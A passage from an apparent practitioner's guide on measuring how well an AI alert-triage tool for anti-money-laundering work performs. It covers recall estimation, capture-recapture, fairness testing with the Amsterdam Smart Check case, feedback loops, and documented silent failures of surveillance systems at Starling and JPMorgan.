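As with the human baseline, the adjudicators also check a random sample of the alerts that both closed. Suppose they examine 600 of the 9,420 and find one that deserved escalation. Each alert in the sample represents 15.7 alerts (9,420 ÷ 600), so the best estimate is that both closed about 16 alerts that deserved escalation.

But the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 0.93%, which would mean about 87 justified alerts among the 9,420. The next table shows how this would affect recall.

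| Justified alerts that both closed | All justified alerts | Tool's recall | Staff's recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (known cases only) | 410 | 87.8% | 85.4% |
| 16 (best estimate) | 426 | 84.5% | 82.2% |
| 87 (upper limit) | 497 | 72.4% | 70.4% |

An honest report would therefore give the tool's recall as probably about 85% but possibly as low as 72%. If the tool's recall is lower, the staff's figures are lower by a similar amount, so the uncertainty affects the estimates of how well both perform but matters little to the choice between them.

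Smaller samples give much less reliable estimates. If the adjudicators had read only 100 closed alerts and found one that was justified, it would have represented 94 justified alerts, and the tool's estimated recall would have been 71%. If they had found none, the estimate would have been 88%. The main result would therefore have depended on whether the sample happened to include one particular file.

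Cronin and Vickers found this instability in published medical research. One study of a test for cervical cancer reported that it caught 100% of cases after correction for verification bias. The study had 435 participants, of whom 122 had the full examination, and none of those who tested negative was ill. If one of them had been, the corrected figure would have been 70%. By contrast, a heart study with 32 missed cases was fairly stable, since 25 or 40 misses would have moved its result by only about three points. The stability of the estimate depends most on how many misses the checkers find, so a large trial can still give a poor estimate of recall.

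If the bank in the example instead examined 3,000 closed alerts and found five that were justified, the best estimate would still be about 16, but the upper limit would fall to about 37 and the tool's recall could not plausibly be below about 80%. At 20 minutes per file, this would take 1,000 hours instead of 200. That is probably worth the extra time if the tool will close alerts without anyone reading them.

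The bank should also take care over which percentage it reports. HKMA's *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024) describes a bank whose model closes low-risk alerts, subject to sample checks. The bank tracks the percentage of alerts the model wrongly closed, which is useful but can be falsely reassuring. In the example, the tool wrongly closed the 50 justified alerts that only the staff found and an estimated 16 that nobody found. These 66 are only 0.7% of its 9,500 closures but more than 15% of all the alerts that deserved escalation.

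### When a check finds no errors

Suppose the 600 closed alerts had contained no justified case. The best estimate of the number missed would then be zero, but some could still have been missed. A shortcut called the rule of three gives an upper limit: if a check of n cases finds no errors, the 95% upper limit for the true error rate is about 3 ÷ n. This is because, if the true rate were p, the chance of n clean cases in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. The shortcut works well for more than about 30 cases.

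For 600 clean files the limit is 0.5%, or about 47 justified alerts among the 9,420. (The rule puts the whole 5% of doubt on one side, while the earlier limit of 87 came from a two-sided interval. Calculated in the same way as the rule of three, the limit for one find would be about 74.)

The rule is common in drug safety, where a trial may find no case of a feared side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm before relying on a count of zero. A compliance team should do the same. If the reviewers spent two minutes on each file and never looked beyond the tool's summary, finding no problems in 600 files could mean only that the summaries read well.

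The rule also shows that the assurance from a run of error-free cycles depends on how many cases each cycle contains. Suppose a bank ends its parallel run after three consecutive cycles without an error. If each cycle contains 40 cases, the bank has seen 120 cases without an error, and the error rate could still be as high as 2.5%, or 250 errors in 10,000 cases. If each cycle contains 1,000 cases, the upper limit is 0.1%, or 10 errors in 10,000.

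Even the larger figure should be read with care, because most alerts are easy to close correctly. If the bank is mainly worried that the tool will miss justified alerts, the n in the formula should count only those alerts. They make up about 4% of the alerts in the example, so three cycles of 1,000 would contain about 123 of them. If the tool caught them all, its long-run miss rate for justified alerts could still be as high as 2.4%. Three cycles of 40 would contain only about five justified alerts, which is too few for the shortcut, but an exact calculation gives an upper limit of 45%. A tool that misses almost half of the justified alerts could therefore pass a test that requires three clean cycles of 40.

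*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. A bank can likewise apply it to each type of alert. If 30 of its 3,000 clean cases are about charities, the bank has shown only that the tool's error rate on charity alerts is probably below 10%.

### Estimating the missed cases from the overlap

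A method called capture-recapture seems to offer the same information without the reading. Biologists developed it to count animals. If they mark 100 fish and later find marks on half of a new catch, they estimate that the lake holds about 200. Public health researchers use two lists of cases instead of two catches. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* multiplies the number of deaths in one source by the number in the other, then divides by the number in both.

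In the example, the tool found 360 justified alerts, the staff found 350, and 300 were in both groups:

estimated total = 360 × 350 ÷ 300 = 420

Since 410 cases are known, the staff and the tool both missed an estimated 10. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* uses an equivalent formula for the missing cases alone, which gives 60 × 50 ÷ 300 = 10. The tool found 300 of the 350 cases the staff found, or about 86%. If it is equally good at finding the cases the staff missed, its 60 extra finds are about 86% of those, so the staff missed about 70 cases, and the tool also missed about 10 of them.

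The method assumes that the two sources are independent, so that a case the staff miss is no harder for the tool to find than any other. It also assumes that all the cases are about equally easy to find. Neither assumption is likely to hold in compliance work, where a tool trained on analysts' decisions tends to miss the same cases they do.

Splitting the cases by type shows how wrong the estimate can be. Suppose some of the 410 known cases are cash deposits, which are easy to recognise, and the rest are foreign transfers, which are hard.

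| Type of alert | Found by both | Tool only | Staff only | Estimated missed by both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cash deposits | 280 | 20 | 20 | about 1 |
| Foreign transfers | 20 | 40 | 30 | 60 |
| Both types, calculated together | 300 | 60 | 50 | 10 |

The same alerts now give an estimate of about 61 missed cases instead of 10, and the tool's recall falls from 86% to 76%. The large overlap on easy cases had hidden how little the staff and the tool overlapped on hard ones. To allow for this, the French study of homeless deaths made separate estimates where its two sources differed in the kinds of people they covered. A bank that uses the method should do the same for each main type of risk. But splitting the data cannot help with a kind of laundering that neither the staff nor the tool recognises, because such cases appear nowhere in the table.

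This problem is well known in public health. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* notes that the hospital doctors whose diagnoses feed one database often report cases to the other databases too. A case in one database is then more likely to be in another, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. Researchers need at least a third source to check for this, because two sources alone offer no direct way to test the assumptions (*Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*).

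The usual confidence interval does not account for any of this. *Hepatitis A surveillance* uses a version of the formula designed for small samples, with a 95% interval. On the example's figures, it gives a total of 420 with an interval of about 413 to 427, which means both missed between 3 and 17 cases. This estimate looks far more precise than the one from the random sample, which allowed for up to 87, only because the calculation assumes independence.

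Epidemiologists have found a way to make the two sources actually independent. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) uses a random sample of the population as one source, which it calls the anchor stream. Chance alone decides who is in that sample, so being in it is unrelated to being in the other source. It then does not matter how unrepresentative the other source is, as *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) explains.

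The bank's random sample of closed alerts works on the same principle, so its wide interval deserves more trust than the narrow one. The same conditions apply. The bank should draw the sample only after the staff and the tool have finished, link each result to the original alert, and make sure that almost all of the sampled files are available. The adjudicators must also be able to recognise a justified alert, which is the hardest condition to meet. If they miss half of the justified alerts in the sample, the bank's estimate will be half what it should be.

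The overlap estimate is still useful. It costs nothing, and it tends to be too low when its errors come from shared blind spots, so a bank that gets a high figure, such as the 60 missed foreign transfers, has good reason to send its adjudicators to that type of alert first.

### Looking just below the threshold

Random sampling is slow because most closed alerts are harmless, so banks often add below-the-line testing, which checks alerts just under the tool's threshold. HKMA describes how banks decide whether to move the threshold by combining this with above-the-line testing, which checks alerts just over it. If the alerts just below the threshold are nearly as suspicious as those just above, the threshold is probably too high.

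Suppose 420 of the 9,420 alerts that both closed have scores just under the tool's threshold. This time the bank divides its 600 reviews differently, reading all 420 of these and a random 180 of the other 9,000. It finds nine justified alerts among the 420 and none among the 180.

Nine finds are much more useful than one for adjusting the tool, because the team can read them, see what they have in common and work out how much extra work a lower threshold would create. Escalating the whole group would add 420 alerts to catch nine more cases, a precision of about 2%. Most banks would look for a better way to catch them, such as giving the model more information.

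However, the bank now knows less about the other 9,000 alerts. The 180 files reviewed from that group were clean, so by the rule of three its error rate could be as high as 1.7%, or 150 justified cases. The same calculation for the simple random sample gave a limit of about 74 cases across all 9,420 alerts. Reviews near the threshold help the bank tune the tool, but they are a poor basis for estimating how much it misses.

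Some banks try to fill the gap by extrapolation. They measure how quickly the share of justified alerts falls as the score falls, then extend the curve down to the lowest scores. The Dutch Banking Association considers this promising for models that generate their own alerts, because random samples would have to be impractically large. It accepts that the method depends on statistical assumptions and needs further work. The main assumption is that the tool's scores put cases in roughly the right order. If a tool cannot recognise a type of laundering, it may give the lowest scores to customers who launder money that way, and a curve extended from alerts near the threshold will not reveal them.

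The bank can use a parallel run to check this by looking up the tool's scores for the 50 alerts that it closed but the staff found justified. Suppose 35 of them scored just under the threshold and 15 scored close to zero. Lowering the threshold slightly could catch the 35, but catching the 15 would require lowering it almost to zero. The bank should read those 15 files first. If 12 of them involve payments through the same foreign bank, the tool may not be receiving those payments.

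As the Dutch banks point out, a missed alert scores too low for the tool's explanation of the score to reveal much about the suspicious behaviour, so analysts have to sort the missed cases by type of risk themselves.

### Weighing missed cases against false alarms

The trial showed a clear difference in false alarms but not in detection. Whether the bank should use the tool depends on how much worse it considers a missed case than a false alarm.

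Compared with the staff, the tool caught 10 more justified alerts (360 against 350) and raised 90 more false alarms (140 against 50). Replacing the staff's decisions with the tool's would therefore add nine false alarms for each extra case caught. The tool is the better choice if the bank thinks a missed case is more than nine times as harmful as a false alarm, and the staff are better if it thinks the ratio is lower.

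The bank's third option is to keep both and escalate any alert that either would escalate. The table compares the three options, counting the cost of one false alarm as one unit. It leaves out the cases that both missed, since those are the same under every option.

| | Staff alone | Tool alone | Either one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Known justified alerts missed | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| False alarms | 50 | 140 | 170 |
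| Cost if a miss is 5 times as bad | 350 | 390 | 170 |
| Cost if a miss is 20 times as bad | 1,250 | 1,140 | 170 |

Using both looks best by a wide margin. Compared with the staff alone, it catches 60 more cases for 120 more false alarms, or two for each extra case. A tool that is barely worth having as a replacement for staff can be very valuable alongside them, because it finds cases they miss. The zero in the table makes this option look better than it is, though, because "known" cases are by definition those that the staff or the tool found, so using both can't miss any.

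The table also leaves out the time analysts spend on triage, which is usually what a bank wants the tool to reduce. If a first look takes five minutes, 10,000 alerts take 833 hours. If each escalated alert then takes two hours to investigate, the tool's 100 additional escalations add 200 hours compared with the staff, so using the tool alone would still save about 633 hours. Having both the staff and the tool triage alerts would save no time and would add 360 hours of investigation for the tool's 180 extra alerts. A bank that used the tool alone could spend the saved time reading about 1,900 closed alerts at 20 minutes each, and might find some of the cases its staff used to catch.

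The uncertainty in the trial carries over to all these figures. The tool's advantage of 10 cases has a 95% interval from about 11 fewer than the staff to 31 more. At the top of that range, each extra case would come with only about three extra false alarms. At the bottom, the tool would catch fewer cases than the staff and raise more false alarms, so no cost ratio could justify using it alone. The bank should work out its decision for several values in the range. If the decision changes with the value used, the bank needs more data or should use the tool more cautiously.

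The bank could also raise the tool's threshold until it escalates 400 alerts instead of 500, the same number as the staff, and count the justified ones again. Both would then require the same number of investigations, so the bank could compare them without agreeing on a cost ratio. To choose between two tools, the bank can compare them across all possible thresholds. The Dutch Banking Association prefers to do this with the area under the precision–recall curve rather than the more common area under the ROC curve. A tool can score very well on the ROC measure by correctly handling the huge number of harmless cases, even if it is poor at finding the rare suspicious ones.

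A single cost ratio also gives every missed case the same weight, although a student who lent her account to a friend matters less than a company that launders millions. The Dutch banks therefore want any recall figure to come with a judgement of how serious the missed cases are. In the example, someone should read the 50 cases that only the staff found and the 60 that only the tool found, and grade how serious each one is without knowing which group it came from.

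Senior managers should set the cost ratio before they see the results, and write down why they chose it. A bank may exaggerate the cost of a miss, because a supervisor can punish it for failing to file a report but rarely for filing a useless one. This encourages the defensive reports that the Wolfsberg Group complains about. A false alarm can also do harm that does not appear in the bank's accounts, such as leaving an innocent shopkeeper unable to pay her suppliers while the bank investigates. The bank can use the ratio only to set its threshold, not to decide whether to report a suspicious customer whom an investigator has found.

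## Looking for harm nobody intended

A bank that replaces its alert system might aim to cut false alerts by 40% without missing more suspicious customers. A tool can meet that target and still treat some customers much worse than others, or lead staff to move conversations to channels the bank cannot see. US prosecutors ask how companies curb such consequences. Overall precision and recall do not reveal them, so the bank has to look for each kind of harm separately.

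### Fewer false alerts and a wider gap

Suppose a bank has 90,000 customers in group A and 10,000 in group B, whose families came from abroad. The table shows how many harmless customers the old system and the new tool flag in a year.

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Customers | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrongly flagged by the old system | 900 (1.0%) | 300 (3.0%) | 1,200 |
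| Wrongly flagged by the new tool | 350 (0.39%) | 250 (2.5%) | 600 |

The tool halves false alerts, which beats its target. But group B's false-alert rate was 3 times group A's under the old system and is now about 6.4 times. Group B makes up a tenth of the customers and gets 42% of the false alerts, up from 25%. Chance doesn't explain the increase, since the 95% confidence interval for the new ratio runs from about 5.5 to 7.6.

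Both groups are better off with the tool, and going back to the old system would wrongly flag 50 more people in group B and help nobody. The absolute gap between the groups has barely moved, from 2.0 to 2.1 percentage points. However, the tool removed 61% of group A's false alerts and only 17% of group B's, which suggests that it recognises harmless behaviour much better in group A than in group B. This may also be indirect discrimination, a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The bank should find out what causes the remaining 250 alerts. If half of them follow cash deposits after a religious holiday, for example, the bank could give the model information about the holiday.

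The figure of 250 may be too low. If investigators are quicker to suspect people in group B, they will report some harmless customers and record those alerts as justified. Adjudicators can check for this bias by judging a sample of files with names and birthplaces hidden.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried harder than most organisations to avoid unequal treatment. Its Smart Check model scored welfare applications to decide which ones an investigator should examine, a screening that caseworkers had previously done. The city wanted the model to avoid bias, outperform caseworkers and lead to fewer investigations, with more of them ending in rejection. In *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports describes how it examined the model using results that the city calculated for the newsroom. Investigators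 could demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, so a false alert did harm even if the city later approved the application.

The model used 15 pieces of information, not including gender or ethnic background. The city trained it on past investigations. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they screened.

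The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants, and the city compared its errors with those of caseworkers. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The caseworkers were also biased, but they wrongly investigated women more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants apparently less often than Dutch ones.

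Whether a model looks biased, and against whom, depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports gives four for the city's first model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants needing no investigation who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants who needed no investigation | 39.6% | 33.3% |

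The first three measures show non-Dutch applicants at a disadvantage. On the last, Dutch applicants do worse, because a larger share of the alerts about them were wrong. The city chose to equalise the second measure, so that needless investigations would burden every group equally.

If the groups differ in how often they need investigation, an imperfect model generally cannot close all of these gaps, but a more accurate model can narrow several at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in stating that narrowing one gap always widens another. Suppose a bank has two groups of 10,000 customers, with 50 deserving an alert in the first and 150 in the second. Its tool catches 80% of the deserving customers in each group and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Harmless customers in both groups are equally likely to be flagged, but only about 29% of the alerts in the first group are justified,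 compared with 55% in the second.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants who had needed investigation and more to those who had not, and did the opposite for Western applicants. On the old applications, this almost removed the gap in wrongful flags between the two groups. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, which the city had not intended.

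From June to August 2023 the model screened all incoming applications, and new biases appeared. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and the share that found a problem hardly improved. The city had promised in the Dutch government's algorithm register to decide after the pilot whether the new way of working was better for residents. It found that the model was still not fair and effective, according to the Pulitzer Center, and announced in late November 2023 that it would shelve the project.

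The training data probably explain the extra investigations. A model trained on cases where half needed investigation will tend to flag too many people when far fewer need it. The city could have corrected this by raising the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Some of it could be chance, since three months is a short trial. If the model had wrongly flagged 100 of 1,000 men and 122 of 1,000 women, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eight.

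The model fully replaced the caseworkers during the pilot, which made the cause harder to find. If the city had still sent the caseworkers a random fifth of the applications, it could have checked whether the new pattern came from the model or from a change in who was applying.

### Testing when the law restricts the data

A bank cannot compare groups unless it knows who belongs to which. EU data protection law generally prohibits organisations from processing data on ethnicity or religion, with narrow exceptions. Deleting these fields does not make a model fair, as Amsterdam found, because other information can stand in for them. For example, a monthly donation to a mosque may indicate a customer's religion.

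In its chapter on fairness, the Dutch Banking Association recommends two main comparisons: each group's share of the alerts against its share of the customers, and false positive rates between groups. The first comparison needs no investigation results, but it can't show whether a difference is justified. The association wants banks to agree on the measure with their business, legal and privacy staff, and to make the first assessment before the model's output can affect anyone.

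It also points out that Article 76 of the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation will let banks process sensitive data when necessary to prevent money laundering. Banks must inform customers, keep the data accurate and secure, and prevent discriminatory decisions. A fairness test may not count as "necessary" for this purpose, so a bank should take legal advice before relying on the article.

The bank can do much of the testing with data it already holds. Customer files usually include age, sex and nationality, which are not in the specially protected categories, though the bank still needs a lawful reason to use them. If investigation results are missing, the association suggests comparing the model's output with external statistics, such as national datasets.

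If the bank doesn't know customers' backgrounds, it can also use public statistics to compare neighbourhoods. In the earlier example, suppose group B makes up 60% of the customers in some neighbourhoods and 10% in others. If each group's false-alert rate is the same everywhere, the new tool wrongly flags about 1.7% of customers in the first kind of neighbourhood and 0.6% in the second. The ratio is about 2.8 between neighbourhoods but 6.4 between the groups, so a modest difference between neighbourhoods can reflect a much larger one between groups. A difference between neighbourhoods can also have an innocent cause, such as a street market whose traders all pay in cash.

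Another test needs no data on customers' backgrounds. The tester copies several hundred past files, changes only the names and runs both versions through the tool. If a payment to "Jansen" passes and the same payment to "El Amrani" raises an alert, the name is affecting the result. This test won't detect indirect effects, such as those of a rule about transfers to Morocco. Guessing every customer's ethnicity from their surname would be more thorough, but it would create the kind of data the law restricts.

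If the bank finds a gap, the association's suggested remedies include correcting the data, reweighting the training cases and setting different thresholds for different groups. Separate thresholds are the most legally awkward, because the bank must know each customer's group and openly treat people differently because of it. After any remedy, the bank should test the other groups again, given what happened to parents in Amsterdam.

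### What research on Dutch banks has found

Early in 2024, Dutch banks concluded from a self-assessment that there seemed to be little or no structural discrimination and that customers hardly ever complained of it, according to a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. But the self-assessment report from the Dutch banking association (NVB, 2024) shows that every participating bank accepted that it might be missing some signals.

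Customers gave a different account. Hollander and van Werkhooven (2025), in *Ervaren discriminatie bij dienstverlening door banken en betaalinstellingen*, surveyed 4,643 people for the Dutch finance ministry. Of those who had been in contact with a bank or payment firm in the previous two years, 4.9% said they had experienced discrimination, down from 6.5% in 2024, and another 2.5% were unsure. The share who said they had experienced it was 9% among people with a non-European migration background, down from 14%, and 4% among people with no migration background. Excessive checking was the most common complaint, and more people than before reported that a bank had refused them a service.

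The survey measures what people felt and does not establish that any bank broke the law. It also covers far more than monitoring. Of the people who experienced or suspected discrimination, 13% were dealing with questions about a payment and 20% were arranging a mortgage. Among the reasons they gave, age and financial situation were each mentioned by 45%, and migration background or nationality by 39%.

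Individual cases provide firmer evidence. In July 2024 the Netherlands' human rights institute found that the bank ING had discriminated against two customers by making extra checks because of foreign surnames, according to Dutch News' *ING apologises for discriminatory impact of anti-fraud checks* (2025). ING had blocked one customer's €100 transfer because the recipient had an Arabic name. In a letter to customers, ING (2025) reported that most of the discrimination its customers experienced arose during legally required checks, such as those against money laundering. It apologised for asking needless questions and for overlooking customs such as using cash during religious holidays.

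The Dutch central bank, DNB, surveyed 26 banks and 13 payment firms. Its report, *Discriminatie Bewust Tegengaan* (2025), credits the banks with clear progress but describes indirect discrimination as their most widespread weakness and the hardest to fix. Many banks had judged where the risk lay by how much a process relied on human judgement rather than automation. DNB objected that automated processes can also be biased, depending on their design and data. It added that writing more politely to customers doesn't address bias that arises before anyone contacts them, which is the stage at which an alert model operates.

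None of this research compared false-alert rates between groups, so it cannot show how much the models, the investigators and the letters each contribute to the problem. A bank with several years of alerts could start to find out from its own records.

### Customers who are refused or dropped

A false alert may lead to a customer losing their account, which can make the tool look better. Suppose 100 of the 250 people wrongly flagged in group B leave or have their accounts closed. If the tool tends to flag the same people every year, it might wrongly flag only 150 of the remaining 9,900 the next year. The group's false alert rate would fall from 2.5% to about 1.5% because 100 of the people the tool had wrongly flagged were no longer customers.

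To avoid this mistake, the bank should follow everyone who was a customer on the launch date, including those who leave. It can then compare the departure rate in the six months after a false alert with the rate among similar customers who had none. If the rates are 12% and 4%, the alerts are probably driving people away, even if most of those who left closed their own accounts. For new customers, the bank should count abandoned applications as well as refusals, and have adjudicators re-examine a random sample without knowing the original decision.

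Exclusion can also result from a bank's policy. Half of the banks in the DNB survey had examined whether their policy on acceptable risk could discriminate, and some of those wrongly assumed that refusing customers on anti-money-laundering grounds could never be discriminatory. The law does not require banks to shut out whole sectors, and DNB considers doing so undesirable because people need payments to take part in the economy. If a bank's policy excludes a sector, a tool that applies it perfectly will cause the same harm faster.

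### A model that learns from its own alerts

A hypothetical bank serves two districts, north and south, each with 5,000 customers, of whom 50 are laundering money. The old rules raise 300 alerts in the north and 100 in the south. One alert in ten leads to a report in both places, so the bank files 30 reports about northern customers and 10 about southern ones. A model trained on those reports rates northern customers as three times as risky. The next year, it raises 360 alerts in the north and 40 in the south, which lead to 36 and 4 reports, respectively. The new reports make northern customers look nine times as risky, although nothing about the customers has changed.

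Precision stays at 10% in both districts throughout, so the usual reports show nothing wrong. If someone complains that the north gets most of the false alerts, the bank's own figures will seem to justify the imbalance. The Dutch Banking Association warns that models trained on biased historical data can create such loops. It also recommends feeding analysts' findings back into retraining, which will strengthen a loop if the findings come only from alerts.

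The most direct check is to investigate a random sample of unflagged customers in each district. In the second year, samples of 1,000 from each would find about three launderers in the north and nine in the south. This difference could be due to chance, so the bank may need to combine samples from several years. It should also use these cases in training, weighted by how many customers each one represents.

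Cases that reach the bank by other routes, such as police requests and tips from branch staff, provide an easier way to spot a possible problem. If they come equally from both districts while the model's alerts come mostly from one, the bank should examine the model more closely. The bank should therefore record how it first learned of every case it uses for training.

### Changes in how staff and customers behave

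Employees who know that software reads their messages may have sensitive conversations elsewhere. Suppose a trading desk sends 12,000 messages a month and a new tool flags 60 of them. Six months later the desk sends 8,000 messages and the tool flags 40, while the number of deals has stayed at 300. The tool still flags five messages in every thousand, so the fall in alerts isn't evidence of better conduct. Each deal now produces about 27 messages instead of 40, which may mean that some conversations have moved elsewhere.

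The missing messages may be on private phones, or staff may have started talking face to face. Reviewers can look for replies to messages that are not in the archive, and for phrases such as "call me on the other number". They should also compare the desk with one that does not yet use the tool, because a new chat system or a change of manager could have the same effect. An anonymous staff survey is a better next step than searching private phones, which would be intrusive and often illegal.

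A tool can also discourage people from reporting concerns, because they assume it has already detected the problem. The bank should therefore count justified reports as well as all reports. For example, branch staff might have referred 50 customers a month before the tool was introduced, with investigators finding 10 of the referrals justified. If staff now refer 25 customers and 10 of the referrals are justified, the bank has not lost any justified referrals. If only 5 are justified, it may be losing half of the useful ones. This does no harm if the tool now flags the missing customers itself, so someone should check whether it does.

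Customers adapt as well. A shopkeeper who has twice had to explain a deposit above €10,000 may start paying in €9,000 at a time to avoid being asked again. A monitoring system may flag this as structuring, so an honest customer who is trying to avoid one false alert can cause another. The bank can plot deposit sizes before and after launch. A new cluster just below a threshold is a reason to ask some of those customers why they changed their deposits before treating them as suspects.

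### Investigators who lose practice

If a tool closes the easy alerts and drafts the files for the rest, investigators get less practice at finding evidence themselves, and new staff may never learn how. This loss of skill can stay hidden until the tool breaks down and the team has to take over. It also weakens the bank's other checks, because the adjudicators who judge the tool usually come from the same team.

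The bank can test for this by giving investigators some cases without the tool's score, summary or recommendation, and comparing the results with the human baseline from before launch. The cases should be new but equally difficult, so the bank can set aside part of its original test set for this purpose. Suppose the team caught 75 of 100 deserving cases before launch and catches 65 of 100 a year later. A drop of this size would happen by chance about one time in eight. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the bank needs about 325 deserving cases in each round. A team of 20 could review that many in eight months if each person handled two a month, mixed in with harmless ones.

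Results for long-serving and new staff should be kept separate, because a fall in the average may only mean that experienced people have left. If the long-serving staff have also got worse, the obvious remedy is regular work without the tool, and the cases done that way can serve as both practice and test.

### Setting up the search before launch

The bank should list the possible harms before the tool goes live, while it can still collect figures from the old process. Investigators, branch staff and complaint handlers should help draw up the list, along with the developers. *Tegengaan van discriminatie door banken* (2026), a study of five banks by the Dutch conduct regulator, AFM, reports that the leading ones also sought out representatives of minority groups to understand how discrimination arises.

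Each harm then needs an indicator, a comparison and a threshold that obliges someone to investigate. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Possible harm | Indicator | Compare with | Investigate if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal false alerts | False-alert rate by age, sex, nationality and neighbourhood | The year before launch | The ratio between two groups rises by a quarter |
| Customers refused or dropped | Refusals, closures and abandoned applications | The year before launch, by group | Any group's rate rises by a third |
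| Learning from its own alerts | Share of training cases first found by other means | The first training set | The share falls by half |
| Staff avoiding monitored channels | Messages per deal | The same desk before launch, and a desk without the tool | It falls by a quarter for two months |
| Staff reporting fewer concerns | Justified reports from staff | The same quarter of the previous year | The number falls by a third |
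| Investigators losing skill | Recall on cases handled without the tool | The human baseline | It falls by ten percentage points |

In the opening example, the ratio's rise from 3 to 6.4 would have easily crossed the first threshold. The bank should also set a limit on the starting ratio, because an old system that already flagged one group three times as often as another is a poor standard of fairness.

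A bank that checks ten groups every month makes 120 comparisons a year. If each has a 5% chance of a false warning, the bank should expect about six false warnings a year. It can repeat a check on new data before changing the model, unless the possible harm is serious enough to act at once. When it compares results across years, it should also line up religious holidays by their dates in each year. Ramadan starts about 11 days earlier every year, so a bank that compares one April with the next could mistake a change in the calendar for a change in the tool.

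Complaints can reveal harms that nobody put on the list, but a low number of complaints does not prove that there is little harm. Ten of the 13 payment firms in DNB's survey had received no complaints about discrimination, which DNB thought might mean that customers found it hard to complain. AFM warns that people vulnerable to discrimination are less likely to complain to their bank. It wants banks to record discrimination complaints separately, ask community organisations what they are hearing, and give people they have refused as customers a way to complain.

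The bank should open this channel several months before launch. If it opens the channel and switches on the tool in the same week, it will not know whether a rise in complaints comes from the tool or from the new form.

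## Monitoring the tool after launch

A tool can pass every test before launch and later stop working without anyone noticing. The best-documented failures of this kind involved conventional automated systems, not AI, but they are a good guide to what can go wrong with AI tools because these depend on the same kinds of data feeds, settings and lists.

### Failures that lasted for years

Starling, a British digital bank, screens its customers' names against the UK's list of people under financial sanctions. In January 2023 its compliance staff found that the system had raised no alerts about individual customers since 1 July 2022. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) later fined the bank £29 million, partly for this. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a wrong setting dating from July 2017 made the system compare customers with only 39 of the 3,088 listed people, those who had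 UK citizenship or residency.

Starling had no formal method for testing its screening and no reports on alert volumes. The FCA had told the bank in writing in March 2021 that Starling was screening only against people with UK links. When Starling corrected the setting and screened its 3.5 million customers again, it had about 48,000 alerts to review. At least one sanctioned person had opened an account.

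From 2014 to 2021, JPMorgan failed to load billions of order messages from one US exchange, more than 99% of the messages there, into its trade surveillance systems, which search orders and trades for signs of market manipulation. According to the *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)* (2024) from the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, the bank checked every quarter that some of its data were complete, but left out feeds that came directly from exchanges because it assumed that such a "golden source" needed no testing. It discovered the problem in June 2021 while connecting a new exchange. Nine months earlier, it had described its improved surveillance to the CFTC, by its own account unaware of the gap. The CFTC fined the bank $200 million, half of it offset by payments to other agencies, and the OCC (2024) fined it $250 million.

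The FCA's *Market Watch 79* (2024) describes three more failures at unnamed firms. Firm A bought a system that raised an insider-dealing alert only when a large price move coincided with a news story, but nobody had switched on the news feed. Firm B built its own model for corporate bonds. Because of a coding mistake, the model raised an alert only if the firm also traded the bond on the day its price moved, so it could miss suspicious trades in bonds that seldom changed hands. Firm C used a separate data feed to capture the orders that some clients sent directly to one exchange, but those orders never reached its surveillance system.

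| Failure | How long it lasted | How it came to light | Check that would have revealed it soonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling | 5½ years | An internal review | A test customer with the name of a listed person living abroad |
| JPMorgan | About 7 years | Connecting a new exchange | Comparing message counts with the exchange's own |
| Firm A | Over 3 years | A question from the regulator | A test trade before a price move and a news story |
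| Firm B | Several years | A concern raised by trading staff | A test trade in a rarely traded bond |
| Firm C | Several years | Not published | Comparing order counts in the feed and the surveillance system |

Firm B's fault was the hardest to notice because the model kept producing good alerts, some of which led to reports to the regulator. The FCA also reviewed how nine investment banks tested one type of surveillance model. About half concentrated on calibration, which means checking whether thresholds are set correctly. That would have been little help to these three firms, because none of their faults was in a threshold.

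There appears to be no confirmed public case yet of an AI compliance tool failing silently in this way, but two American cases from 2026 are similar. In the first, a savings bank's automated triage system closed a very high share of its alerts, including ones that staff should have examined, because of faults in its logic, data and method. The National Law Review's *The OCC’s Recent Consent Order Is a Warning for Community Banks* does not state whether the system used AI. In the second, Bank of America received penalties of more than $1.2 billion in October. Crowley and Priamursky (2026), in *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy*, report that from 2019 to 2023 between 18% and 44% of the suspicious activity the bank's system captured never reached an investigator. They describe the system as following fixed rules and say it is unclear whether the bank used AI.

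The first five checks below are ordered roughly from fastest to slowest. A count of records can reveal a fault the next morning, while a sample of closed cases may take months to reveal one. The remaining checks are mainly for tools that use a language model.

### Checking that all the data arrived

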